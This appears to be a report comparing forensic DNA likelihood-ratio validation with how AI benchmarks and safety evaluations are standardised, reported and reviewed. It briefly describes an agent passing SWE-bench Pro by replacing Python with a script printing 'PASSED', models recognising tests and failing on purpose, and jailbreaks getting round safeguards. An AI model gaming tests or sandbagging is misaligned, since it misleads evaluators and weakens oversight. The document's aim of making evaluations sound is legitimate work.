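The inequality holds because every y is at least x, and the probabilities under H1 cannot add up to more than 1. So on average, a true non-contributor gets an LR of 100 or more in at most 1 in 100 cases. It also follows that the average LR of non-contributors is 1, as van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) show in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*. Most non-contributors get an LR close to zero, and a few get a large one.

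A program that gave everyone an LR of 1 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, so a good program has to do well on both tests. One mixture in the slides came close to this. Four people had each left 1 to 4 picograms of DNA, less than one cell's worth. The average LR for simulated non-contributors was 0.93, near the ideal of 1, but the real contributors' LRs were only 4 to 7.

### Testing an LR of a billion

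If a program is calibrated, at most one non-contributor in a billion should get a likelihood ratio (LR) of a billion or more. Suppose a laboratory tests a million non-contributors and none gets an LR that high. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, in which case a reported LR of a billion should be no more than about 300,000. Checking the one-in-a-billion rate directly would take more than a billion tests.

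Importance sampling gets around this. Researchers simulate more people who fit the mixture than chance would produce, then correct for the oversampling. The example in the slides uses a single locus, where allele *a* has a frequency of 2% and Q stands for any other allele. In the table, the weight measures how well each genotype accounts for the data. The average weight in the population is 0.7 × 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0392 = 0.012, and the LR is a genotype's weight divided by that average.

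| Genotype | Share of population | Weight | LR | Correction (share ÷ weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a,a | 0.0004 | 0.7 | 58 | 0.00057 |
| a,Q | 0.0392 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.13 |
| Q,Q | 0.9604 | 0 | 0 | Never drawn |

Random simulation would produce the useless genotype Q,Q 96% of the time. With 20 loci like this one, someone who fits at every locus would turn up about once in 10²⁸ simulations. Importance sampling instead draws a,a 70% of the time and a,Q 30% of the time, then multiplies each LR by a factor that corrects for the changed probabilities. The average is 0.7 × 58 × 0.00057 + 0.3 × 25 × 0.13, or about 1, as it should be. For one two-person mixture, 1,000 importance-sampled simulations were equivalent to about 10²¹ random ones.

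This method is good at catching errors in the calculation, but it can miss a bad model of the DNA data. If the program swapped the two weights, the LRs would be 11 and 25, and the average would still be 1, because dividing by the average weight guarantees it. To check the weights themselves, researchers need real mixtures from known people, and they can't make billions of those.

Very large likelihood ratios (LRs) rest partly on assumptions, such as the independence of the loci. According to *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, UK laboratories still report any LR above a billion as about a billion, a precaution that dates from when scientists had done less work on independence. The article calls the practice peculiar today but adds that laboratory errors limit the value of a large LR. If sample mix-ups falsely implicate someone once in 100,000 cases (an invented figure),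 the evidence cannot support an LR much above 100,000, however large the calculated one is.

### When two calibrated programs disagree

Two calibrated programs can still give different LRs for the same sample, because calibration describes how a program does on average over many cases. In the earlier example of a missing peak, the LR was 20 with a low threshold and 1.4 with a high one. A program using either threshold can be calibrated, but the high threshold discards information, so the program using it discriminates less well. A court should normally give more weight to the program that discriminates better.

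Large reversals, such as the one in the threshold test, are harder to explain. If both settings were calibrated, a non-contributor would get an LR of 15,000 or more at most once in 15,000 cases, and a contributor would get an LR of 1/9,000,000 or less at most once in 9 million cases. If reversals of this size happen repeatedly, at least one of the settings is probably miscalibrated.

Alladio and colleagues proposed calling the evidence inconclusive whenever two programs' LRs fall on opposite sides of 1, and otherwise reporting the more conservative one. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* objects that cases aren't decided at an LR of 1. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect contributed DNA at 1 to 10,000. LRs of 500 and 50,000 are on the same side of 1, but the first brings the odds to 1 to 20 and the second to 5 to 1. LRs of 0.5 and 2 are on opposite sides,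 but neither would much affect the outcome.

### Three quantities a benchmark score can estimate

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, much as an LR depends on the sample, the program and the program's settings. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016), Lund and Iyer argue that an LR can be useful to other people as a score, interpreted by comparing it with other results from the same process. Similarly, a benchmark score of 62% is most informative when compared with other models' scores in the same harness.

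Chouldechova and colleagues add that two scores are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. They imagine a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

Evaluators use benchmark scores to estimate at least three quantities. One is *performance under a fixed setup*, the model's long-run success rate S(h) in one stated setup h. The setup includes the harness, its settings and any limits on time or computing power. Evaluators can measure this rate directly by running the model repeatedly.

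*The best attainable performance* is the highest S(h) among the setups a stated budget allows. Nobody can try them all, so each measured score only shows that the best is at least about that high. The budget has to limit outside help as well as time and money. Otherwise the scaffold could produce the score by itself, as in the test where a script with no AI model scored 96.8.

*Performance in real use* is the average success rate over people's actual tasks and setups, weighted by how common they are. It is the hardest to estimate from a benchmark, because users bring different tasks and can correct the model along the way. Hardy and colleagues caution that even a score that carries over to similar tasks does not show that the benchmark represents all real uses.

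### When do two harnesses contradict each other?

Suppose the same model scores 62% in harness A and 48% in harness B on the same 500 tasks. Harness A has tools chosen for the benchmark and allows eight hours per task. Harness B is a commercial coding product with a one-hour limit. Two runs of the same agent typically differ by about 2 points, so a 14-point difference is far too large to be chance. Whether the scores conflict depends on what the evaluators claim.

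| What both evaluators claim to report | Do 62% and 48% conflict? |
|---|---|
| How the model does in their own setup | No, each score is right for its setup |
| The best the model can do in eight hours | Yes, A's result shows that 48% is too low, and 62% may be too low as well |
| How the model does for users of the product on similar tasks | Yes, and B is the better estimate because it matches what users have |
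| The score in one published standard setup | Yes, at least one evaluator departed from the setup or made an error |

Both results can be right if A's evaluator claims to report the best attainable performance and B's evaluator claims to report performance in the product. Readers can't tell which is meant from a headline that gives only the model's name and a percentage.

Agreement between harnesses does not make their results meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the absurd example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Two harnesses using that definition could agree perfectly and still measure nothing of interest.

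### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

If a model breaks into a test network without help, we know it can break into that network. A failure could be due to a lack of ability or to poor elicitation, so the model might still succeed in another setup.

Likelihood ratios make the difference clearer. H1 is the hypothesis that the model can carry out an attack, and H2 is that it can't. In this invented example, a capable model succeeds in 90% of tests with good elicitation and 20% with poor elicitation. Faulty tests record a success for 1% of incapable models.

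| Elicitation | LR after a success | LR after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 | 0.10 / 0.99 ≈ 1/10 |
| Poor | 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 | 0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 1/1.2 |

Even with poor elicitation, a success is fairly strong evidence that a model has the capability, but a failure is almost no evidence that it doesn't. A failure is convincing only if the evaluator can show that a model with the capability would probably have succeeded. Repeating the test doesn't help if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a harness that blocks a necessary tool. NAAIMES treats elicitation as an area where independent evaluators need more specific guidance.

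A success counts as evidence only if the model didn't copy the answer and the judge graded the result correctly. A correct answer to a single multiple-choice question is also weak evidence, because the model may have guessed. Even a valid success shows only what the model can do under the test's conditions, such as the extra access and lack of defenders on Zero Energy.

The same reasoning applies to safety tests. One successful jailbreak shows that someone can get around a model's safeguards, while a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the evaluator chose weak attacks.

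### Where the comparison with DNA fails

The ISFG's position applies only partly to AI. Rerunning a benchmark shows how often the model succeeds, so a fixed setup has a true score, whereas rerunning a DNA program shows only what the program calculates. But the model's ability has no single true value independent of the setup.

AI evaluators can also rerun a model as often as their budget allows, and many of their tasks have known answers. A forensic laboratory may have enough of a crime sample for only a few analyses, and nobody knows for certain who left the DNA. The laboratory has to judge its result using tests of similar samples.

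However, findings about AI go out of date much faster than findings about DNA analysis. A laboratory can keep relying on a validation study while its equipment, software and procedures stay the same, because human DNA doesn't change from year to year. Models and scaffolds change within months. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but this advantage disappeared with Opus 4.6. An estimate of how much a harness affects one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

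A DNA sample also doesn't change in response to being in a validation study rather than a real case. An AI model, however, may recognise a test, for example from an artificial scenario or a familiar task, and then behave more cautiously than usual or fail on purpose. More tasks and reruns would not solve this if the model recognises them too. A valid success would still show a capability, but failures and good behaviour would be weaker evidence than they appear.

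Finally, a suspect cannot change their DNA to get a better result from STRmix, but AI developers can train a model on published tasks or adjust a scaffold until the score rises. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that keeps its test data from developers. Withholding the data makes it much harder to train on the answers, although developers can still train on similar tasks. It also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues could correct SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks.

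## What would standard evaluation procedures require?

A standard procedure for AI evaluation would require evaluators to score outputs by the same rules and disclose how they produced those outputs. It could let them use different setups. Forensic DNA standards also leave most settings to the laboratory, but require each laboratory to test its setup before using it on real cases.

### Standards for DNA laboratories

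The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a group of North American forensic scientists, has published guidelines on using and validating probabilistic genotyping programs, according to *When algorithms testify*. Validation means testing a program on samples from known people. A draft released for comment in 2025, SWGDAM's *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, sets minimum requirements for the experiments that the FBI's quality standards require a laboratory to run itself.

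The other main document is the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), usually called Standard 018, from the standards board (ASB) of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). According to an AAFS summary, validation studies have to establish a program's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, and define the limits of its use. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* defines sensitivity as the range of LRs to expect for true contributors, specificity as the range to expect for non-contributors, and precision as how much the LR varies when the program repeats an analysis of the same data.

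None of these quantities compares one laboratory with another. Standard 018 also doesn't cover how to use the LR, and a related ASB draft sets no requirements for the population databases that supply allele frequencies. Two laboratories can therefore follow the standard and still report different LRs for the same sample. Under the standard, though, each laboratory should know how its own LRs behave.

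Laboratories have been slow to adopt the standard. In a comment recorded by ASB (2018), a commenter objected that the draft was not retroactive and only advised laboratories that had already validated a program to review their work. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, Texas Department of Public Safety laboratories implemented the standard partly in October 2023 and fully in May 2025, almost five years after its publication.

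A laboratory can also use evidence from the program's developer. In a statement of compliance, Cybergenetics (2023) cites more than 40 studies of TrueAllele, eight of them published in peer-reviewed journals, in response to the requirement that laboratories validate their program. Those studies are useful evidence about the program, but a laboratory with different equipment and staff still has to show that it gets similar results.

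Standards may also suit one program better than another. In *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, Perlin (2025) complains that SWGDAM's draft centres on issues that arise with STRmix and ignores other ways of measuring reliability. He sells a competing program, but the concern is reasonable, and it applies to AI scaffolds too.

### Making two likelihood ratios comparable

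In *Proposed Framework for Comparison of Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems amongst Different Laboratories*, McNevin, Wright and colleagues addressed the problem that validation standards leave open. Two of them, McNevin and Barash, developed the framework into a 14-step procedure in 2024. In it, laboratories compare only the loci they all tested and use the same allele frequencies, population model and propositions (the hypotheses H1 and H2).

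The population model shows why this matters. It corrects for shared ancestry, which makes two people from the same group more likely to share an allele than the overall frequencies suggest. The size of the correction is a number called θ. For a person with two different alleles, each with frequency p, the usual formula for the probability of the genotype is

2(θ + (1 − θ)p)² / ((1 + θ)(1 + 2θ))

If p is 10%, a clean sample that matches the suspect gives an LR of 43 at this locus with θ = 0.01, and 34 with θ = 0.03. Over 20 such loci, the first laboratory's LR is about 140 times the second's, even though both read the sample the same way.

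Agreeing on these choices is enough only for good samples. McNevin and colleagues expect reproducible LRs when the program gives almost no weight to wrong genotypes and when H1 is true. To see why, suppose the real contributor's genotype has a frequency of 2%. A competing genotype has a frequency of 18% and explains the peaks w times as well. If the suspect has the real contributor's genotype, then

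LR = 1 / (0.02 + 0.18w)

On a clean sample, w is close to zero in any program and the LR is 50. On a weak sample, one program might set w at 0.1 and another at 0.5, which gives LRs of 26 and 9. Over ten such loci, the results differ by a factor of about 40,000, even though both programs use the same loci, frequencies and propositions.

If the suspect has the competing genotype instead, the LR becomes w / (0.02 + 0.18w), which depends heavily on how close to zero w is. If one program puts w at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, their LRs differ by a factor of 100, although both results practically rule out the suspect as a contributor. This fits Riman and colleagues' finding that EuroForMix and STRmix differed more often on non-contributors than on contributors.

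The 14 steps therefore remove differences in the final statistics but leave most of the causes described in earlier sections, including the program's model of peak heights. They also produce a second LR for comparison. If a laboratory tested 24 loci and its partner tested 16, this LR uses only the 16, but a court should hear the result from all 24. An AI score suited to comparison can likewise differ from the best available measure of the model.

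### Early standards for AI

In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published OLMES, one of the first attempts at a standard for AI benchmarks. It specifies the prompt format, the solved examples and how to adjust for answer length on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Differences in these choices had made MMLU scores vary between harnesses in 2023.

OLMES tests each model both with lettered options and by comparing the probabilities of the written answers, then keeps the higher score. Using only lettered options would have underestimated small models, which often do badly in that format. The rule is fair to models that do well with lettered options and to those that don't, because it chooses the format for every model by the same procedure. But OLMES covers short questions, and a similar rule for agents would need a list of permitted scaffolds.

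Shared harnesses put such rules into software. NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, recommends established ones such as Inspect and Moonshot because they handle errors and keep logs uniformly and spare evaluators from writing their own faulty code. Two evaluators can still run the same software with different settings, so NAAIMES also asks for the model version, the host, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates and the scoring settings.

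The most prominent official guidance is AI 800-2, a voluntary draft that NIST released in January 2026. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST took comments until March 31. AI 800-2 was probably still a draft in early December, since the NAAIMES guidance completed in July linked to the draft and NIST's list of updates early that month showed no final version. NIST has since turned to tests of uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on how to measure it.

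Voluntary guidance can gain more authority than intended. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results are increasingly used for regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address evaluations used for certification.

Guided by the draft, NAAIMES names three aims for an evaluation: comparability, similarity to real use, and control of costs. These aims conflict, and the network's most useful rule is about when to prioritise comparability. Evaluators should always score outputs with the same criteria and graders. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the evaluation's purpose, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

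Common publication formats would help people find comparable results. A score may now appear on a leaderboard, in a paper or in a developer's announcement, with different details in each. A shared format would give every score the same fields, so software could find all the results from one scaffold version and flag any blank fields. Results produced with different settings would still not be comparable.

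### Disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score should come with a "Harness Card". It has seven parts:

- the computing environment and its limits
- the tools and their error messages
- how the scaffold shortens or retrieves earlier context
- when the scaffold retries, delegates or stops
- which logs it keeps
- how it checks the model's work
- what the agent has permission to do

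A card for Zhang and colleagues' most elaborate scaffold, for example, would list 50 steps per task, 120 seconds per step, a context of 32,000 tokens, three retries after an error, and a check of every output. They hope that comparing two cards will help readers work out whether the model or the harness caused a difference in scores. But if two scaffolds differ in both retries and context limits, the cards only show that either could be the cause, and readers would need an experiment to find out which one matters.

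They therefore also recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with everything else held constant. They want evaluators to report, among other statistics, how often the models switch rank between scaffolds. When they tested three models, GPT-5.4 came first in the simplest scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the middle one and GLM-5.1 in the most elaborate.

| Model | Simplest scaffold | Middle scaffold | Most elaborate scaffold |
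|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

This counts as six reversals out of a possible nine. But each score comes from two runs of 100 tasks, and Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle scaffold is one extra success in 200 attempts. Several of the reversals could easily be due to chance, so a count of reversals needs error bars.

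### A specification

The table sets out what a standard procedure would require for two kinds of score. For a fixed-scaffold score, the evaluator uses the same setup for every model. For a best-effort score, the evaluator may adapt the setup to each model within a stated budget.

| Item | Fixed-scaffold score | Best-effort score |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access route | Exact version, host, sampling and reasoning settings, and whether safeguards are on | Same version, with the best host and settings found |
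| Prompts | Same text for every model | Adapted on separate tasks, then published |
| Scaffold | One named version | Any version, with a record of those tried |
| Tools | One list, with no access to published solutions | Any tools that don't supply the answer |
| Token and time budget | Same for every attempt | Larger, but still the same for every model |
| Hardware limits | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power | Same rule, with higher limits if needed |
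| Number of runs | At least two of every task | At least two of every task kept for the final test |
| Scoring code | One published version | Identical |
| Judge | One version, with its error rates measured on each system's outputs | Identical, with error rates measured again |
| Failed runs | Repeat after a technical fault; count as a failure if the agent uses up its budget | Identical |

Scoring is the same in both columns, as NAAIMES recommends. It should also happen somewhere the agent cannot reach. SWE-bench Pro originally ran its tests in the environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without changing the code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Their new version copies the agent's changes into a fresh environment and tests them there.

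The procedure should include controls, as a laboratory's does. Dan and colleagues checked that each of the 642 tasks passed with its official solution and failed when no changes were submitted. Such checks take little effort and catch many broken tasks before a model is run.

Evaluators have to settle the rule for crashed runs in advance because each option gives a different score. Suppose an agent solves 350 of 500 tasks, fails 130 and crashes on 20. Counting the crashes as failures gives 70.0%, and leaving them out gives 72.9%. If the evaluator repeats the 20 attempts and the agent solves 5, the score is 71.0%. Leaving crashes out assumes that those tasks were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful if hard tasks use more memory. The hardware limits help evaluators identify technical faults. The evaluator repeats an attempt that stops before it has used the guaranteed memory, but counts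 one that exceeds the maximum as a failure.

Best-effort scores also need to be measured on tasks that weren't used to choose the setup. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good setups on the same 500 tasks and reports the highest score. If scores vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which Bjarnason and colleagues found to be typical, the reported score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. NAAIMES recommends developing the setup on 70% to 80% of the tasks and using the rest only for the final score. This avoids the bias but makes the score less precise, because the standard error is twice as large with 125 held-out tasks as with all 500.

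### Should every model use the same scaffold?

If two models are tested with a single scaffold and receive the same instructions, tools and budget, a large difference in their scores must come from the models or from how well each works with that scaffold. Using a single scaffold is also cheaper, and it prevents developers from improving a score by trying several scaffolds and publishing the best result. Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed scaffold as one of two valid designs.

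But a fixed scaffold can understate what a model can do. OpenClaw's first score of 19%, for instance, mostly measured whether the model could write a patch in a strict format. Reading such a score as an upper limit is dangerous, particularly in a test of hacking or another harmful ability.

The scaffold may also suit some models better than others. In Dan and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 led Inkling by 4.8 points in OpenCode and by 12.5 points in Pi, so a leaderboard that used only Pi would show a much larger gap than one that used only OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues give another example from a vendor's leaderboard, where adding a search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. That example is less convincing because the tool added between 2.1 and 2.2 points to each model. Such similar gains could reverse the order only if the models were nearly tied or if only one of them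 got the tool.

An error in the fixed setup affects every user, and agreement between evaluators won't reveal it. Everyone who ran SWE-bench Pro used the same faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 141 of the 731 tasks because the tests required something the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. Such errors don't always cancel out when models are compared, because one model may guess an unstated requirement that another misses. Using several scaffolds wouldn't have helped, because the tests would have been the same.

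The "locked protocol" of SWE-bench Pro V2 standardizes only part of the harness. It controls network access and grading but lets the scaffold vary, so the published results include Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent. The scores compare these combinations fairly, but they are weaker evidence about the models themselves, such as whether Kimi K3 (97.5%) is as good as GPT-6 Astra (96.9%).

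The CORE-Bench results suggest that fixed scaffolds also become outdated as models change. A standard would need a review date, and evaluators would have to rerun older models on each new version of the scaffold.

### Reporting three results

An evaluator could report both a fixed-scaffold score and a best-effort score, along with scores from a few other scaffolds. In a hypothetical result, a model scores 64% in the standard scaffold and 61% and 66% in two others. On the tasks held out for the final test, it scores 73% with the best setup found and 65% in the standard scaffold. A reader comparing models would start with the 64%, while one worried about misuse would start with the 73%.

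The plan below costs $660 per model for a benchmark of 500 tasks, if each attempt costs about 12 cents. Zhang and colleagues paid that much per attempt for their grid of three models and three scaffolds, which took 1,800 attempts and cost $216 in total.

| Part | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold, 500 tasks, four runs | 2,000 | $240 |
| Two other scaffolds, 500 tasks, two runs each | 2,000 | $240 |
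| Ten trial setups on 100 tuning tasks | 1,000 | $120 |
| Best setup on 125 final tasks, four runs | 500 | $60 |

This is 2.75 times the cost of the standard score alone, before paying anyone to develop the trial setups. Running the other scaffolds on only 100 tasks would save $192 but make the spread almost useless. If reruns vary as much as in Miller's example, three equally good scaffolds would typically differ by 4 to 5 points on 100 tasks, compared with about 2 points on 500.

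Three scaffolds are also too few to estimate how much scores vary between scaffolds in general. If the three scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2 to 25 points, even if the scores contain no measurement error. The evaluator should therefore list the individual scores, so readers can at least see whether a model does unusually badly with one of the scaffolds.

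The best-effort score is imprecise too. Under the same assumptions, with four runs of each setup, the difference between the best and the standard setup on the 125 final tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 8-point gain in the invented result would be too large to put down to chance, but a 4-point gain would not.

Coding tasks at 12 cents per attempt are cheap enough that a leaderboard could reasonably require all three results. If a long hacking task costs $100 per attempt, the same plan costs $550,000 per model, and most evaluators would have to leave out part of it. In that case, someone ranking models should keep the standard scaffold and at least one other. A developer claiming that its model lacks a dangerous ability should spend the money on the best-effort score.

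## What would a foundational validity review of AI evaluations examine?

A foundational validity review would test whether an evaluation method gives correct answers about models whose abilities the reviewers already know. Standard procedures cannot establish this, because evaluators can all follow the same procedure and get the same wrong answer. Two reviews of this kind have covered DNA mixtures. A council of presidential advisers published one in 2016, and NIST finished the other in 2024.

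### The 2016 report on forensic science

In 2015, President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers, what more scientists could do to ensure the validity of forensic evidence. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) draws on more than 2,000 papers and covers methods that compare a crime-scene sample with a possible source, including DNA, fingerprint and bitemark analysis.

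The council distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if tests with known answers show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate. It has validity as applied if the examiner also carried it out reliably in the case at hand. Even a well-tested program can give a wrong answer if the laboratory swaps two tubes. Butler and colleagues recount in their review for NIST that PCAST insisted experience and judgement can never replace tests with known answers.

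PCAST accepted DNA analysis of single-person samples and simple two-person mixtures, such as those from many rape kits. It called probabilistic genotyping programs promising for complex mixtures, but wanted evidence for each program within a stated range of samples. At the time, the published evidence supported some programs for three-person mixtures if the minor contributor had left at least 20% of the DNA and there was enough DNA for the method.

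Many real mixtures fall outside that range. In the public PROVEDIt collection, 76% of the mixtures include someone who contributed less than 20% of the DNA.

The report angered many forensic scientists. Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele, complained that PCAST had ignored published results. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences cited reviews that accused the council of misapplying statistics. Some commentators questioned whether a method needs empirical evidence at all, according to PCAST's January 2017 addendum. The council maintained that researchers had tested complex mixtures only within a limited range.

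The most useful reply came in 2018, when Jo-Anne Bright and her colleagues pooled validation data from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. As expected, LRs became less informative when a person had left little DNA or when there were more contributors. This directly addressed the complaint about range, but it covered only STRmix, and STRmix's developers, including Bright, led the work.

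### NIST's review of DNA mixture interpretation

Congress began funding NIST to review the foundations of forensic methods in 2018. According to NIST's *Scientific Foundation Reviews*, each review looks for the principles behind a method, the evidence that it is reliable, its limits and the gaps in what researchers know. Butler and colleagues published their draft on DNA mixtures in June 2021 and the final version in December 2024. They used four main kinds of evidence:

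| Evidence | Amount | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies of genotyping programs | 72 | Many leave out details such as individual LRs or how many alleles the contributors shared |
| Laboratories' summaries of their own validation studies | 20 | Often charts without the underlying numbers |
| Proficiency tests, which check analysts on samples with known answers | Over 150,000 comparisons in more than ten years | Mostly easy samples |
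| Interlaboratory studies | 20 in 25 years | Most tested older methods |

Their main finding was that outsiders could not use the public data to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is. They also found no public information that clearly linked laboratories' procedures to the validation data behind them. For example, a laboratory might decline to interpret mixtures of more than four people but not publish the results behind that limit. When NIST released the draft, Butler said that many mixtures can be interpreted reliably but that "it is not always clear where people are drawing the line and why" (NIST).

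The proficiency tests show that a large amount of data can be uninformative. Participants did very well, but the typical sample mixed equal volumes of blood and semen from two people and contained plenty of DNA. In the tests where participants interpreted ready-made charts, all 15 false exclusions and 90% of the inconclusive answers came from three-person mixtures. A company began offering tests for users of probabilistic genotyping programs only in 2022.

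Suppose analysts make errors on 0.1% of easy samples and 20% of hard ones. If 95% of the test samples are easy, the overall error rate is 1.1%. A laboratory whose real cases are half easy and half hard would have an error rate of 10%. Adding 100,000 easy samples to the test would make the first figure more precise but no more relevant to that laboratory.

Butler and colleagues use the term "factor space" for the range of conditions a method has to handle. For DNA mixtures, these include the number of contributors, the proportion of DNA from each, how many alleles the contributors share, and the amount and quality of the DNA. A single verdict of "reliable" or "unreliable" would be wrong for some part of this range. Assessing a result in a real case requires validation data from samples of similar complexity.

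### Why NIST declined private inspection

Several laboratories responded to the draft by inviting the NIST team to look at their validation studies in private. The team declined. If it had accepted, people would have had to trust NIST's account of the data instead of the laboratories', still without being able to check the data themselves. Butler and colleagues count evidence as foundational only if anyone who wants to review it can reasonably get access to it.

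This rule limited the team's finding to the public evidence. The team acknowledged that laboratories had more data than it could use, so the finding was not about how well laboratories perform. A private inspection could have revealed whether the unpublished studies were good, but refusing one kept up the pressure to publish. Two public laboratories supplied their STRmix validation summaries during the comment period.

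The 63 sets of comments NIST received on the draft fill a 446-page file. In response, NIST moved its tables of published data and the history of the field into supplements, added newer proficiency tests, and dropped an appendix on training. It also retitled the chapter on reliability. The draft had said there was "not enough publicly available data" for an independent assessment. The final version says, more narrowly, that the public validation data lack the necessary detail.

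In a more important change, Butler and colleagues concluded after reading the comments that they could not have assessed the reliability of LRs in general even with better data, largely because an LR has no true value to compare it with. That is a good reason not to give all DNA mixture analysis a single grade, but the data are still needed because tests with known contributors can measure false exclusions, discrimination and calibration. Butler and colleagues accept this too, and the final version lists the data that such an assessment would need.

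### What an audit can miss

Some laboratories pointed out that outside auditors already check their validation studies for accreditation. But under the FBI's quality standards, an auditor answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the laboratory tested mixtures. The standards require this check only once for each study. Butler and colleagues note that the audit has no way to assess how reliably the method performs.

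Two laboratories could each test 100 mixtures with a minor contributor, with one detecting it in 95 mixtures and the other in 60. Both would get a "yes" if they had documented the study properly.

A similar problem could arise with AI audits. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that it follows similar bills in California and New York. From 2028, the Illinois bill requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes these as audits of safety practices. Such an audit could confirm that a developer ran all its planned tests without showing whether the tests work.

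| An auditor could ask | A reviewer would ask |
|---|---|
| Did the developer test the model for hacking ability? | How often does the test detect that ability in models known to have it? |
| Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Do the framework's thresholds separate dangerous models from harmless ones? |
| Did the developer check its judge against human labels? | How often is the judge wrong about this model's responses? |
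| Did an outside evaluator have access before release? | Was that access enough to find a hidden ability? |

PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing the largest companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. Answers to the questions in the left-hand column would not prove that, but they are still worth having, because a valid test is useless if the developer skips it, and an auditor can inspect internal records that the public never sees. Audits are best suited to checking validity as applied, once a review has established which tests work. Auditors in Illinois could make the yearly audit much more informative by also asking developers for the evidence in the right-hand column.

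### The data a reviewer would need

Butler and colleagues list 14 pieces of information that an independent reviewer would want about each test of a DNA program. The table gives a possible AI counterpart for each. The reviewer would need this information for every attempt, because averages don't show the conditions under which a method fails.

| DNA test | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| 1. Sample number | Task and attempt number |
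| 2. True number of contributors | Actual test conditions, such as starting access, tools and safeguards |
| 3. Amount of DNA | Difficulty, such as how long the task takes a skilled person |
| 4. Degradation of the DNA | Known faults in the task or computing system |
| 5. Number of contributors assumed in the analysis | Test conditions the evaluator assumed |
| 6. Whether H1 is true | Whether the model is known to have the ability |
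| 7. Person of interest's position in the mixture | How well the ability is hidden, for example behind a password |
| 8. Reported log10(LR) | Reported score or verdict |
| 9. DNA data from the mixture | Full record of the attempt, including the files the model produced |
| 10. Person of interest's DNA profile | Correct answer or scoring rule |
| 11. Profiles of known contributors | Help from people, hints or the scaffold |
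| 12. Non-contributor's profile, and whether it is real or simulated | Comparison model without the ability, and how the evaluator obtained it |
| 13. Analytical threshold and instrument | Answer-extraction rule, judge version and model host |
| 14. Program settings | Harness version, prompts, sampling settings and limits |

Some of these pairs match only loosely, but the less obvious ones correspond to real problems. The setup error made rows 2 and 5 differ in the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test. Row 11 would have exposed the benchmark on which a script with no AI model did nearly as well as two leading models.

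Row 6 is usually blank in AI evaluations. Evaluators know whether an answer to a task is right, but they rarely know whether the model has the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often a test misses an ability the model has.

Publication rules could help fill the gaps. Researchers who use digital PCR, a method of counting DNA molecules, complete a checklist when they submit a paper. For each item, they answer "yes" and give its location, or "no" and explain why it is missing. Butler and colleagues recommend something similar for DNA mixture studies. For AI evaluations, a checklist would at least let readers tell whether an item is missing because the evaluator withheld it as dangerous or because nobody recorded it.

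### How the review would work

The reviewers would first *define the claim* precisely enough to test. For example, they might claim that a particular procedure can show whether a model is able to break into a company network without human help. "This benchmark measures hacking ability" is too vague. The reviewers can test the more specific claim on many models because it is about the procedure. Whether an evaluator followed the procedure properly with one new model is a separate question of validity as applied.

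They would then *map the factor space*. For this claim, the factors could include the size of the network, its defences, the model's starting access, the scaffold and the token budget. Three settings for each of these five factors give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Ten attempts at each would total 2,430 per model, which is rarely practical.

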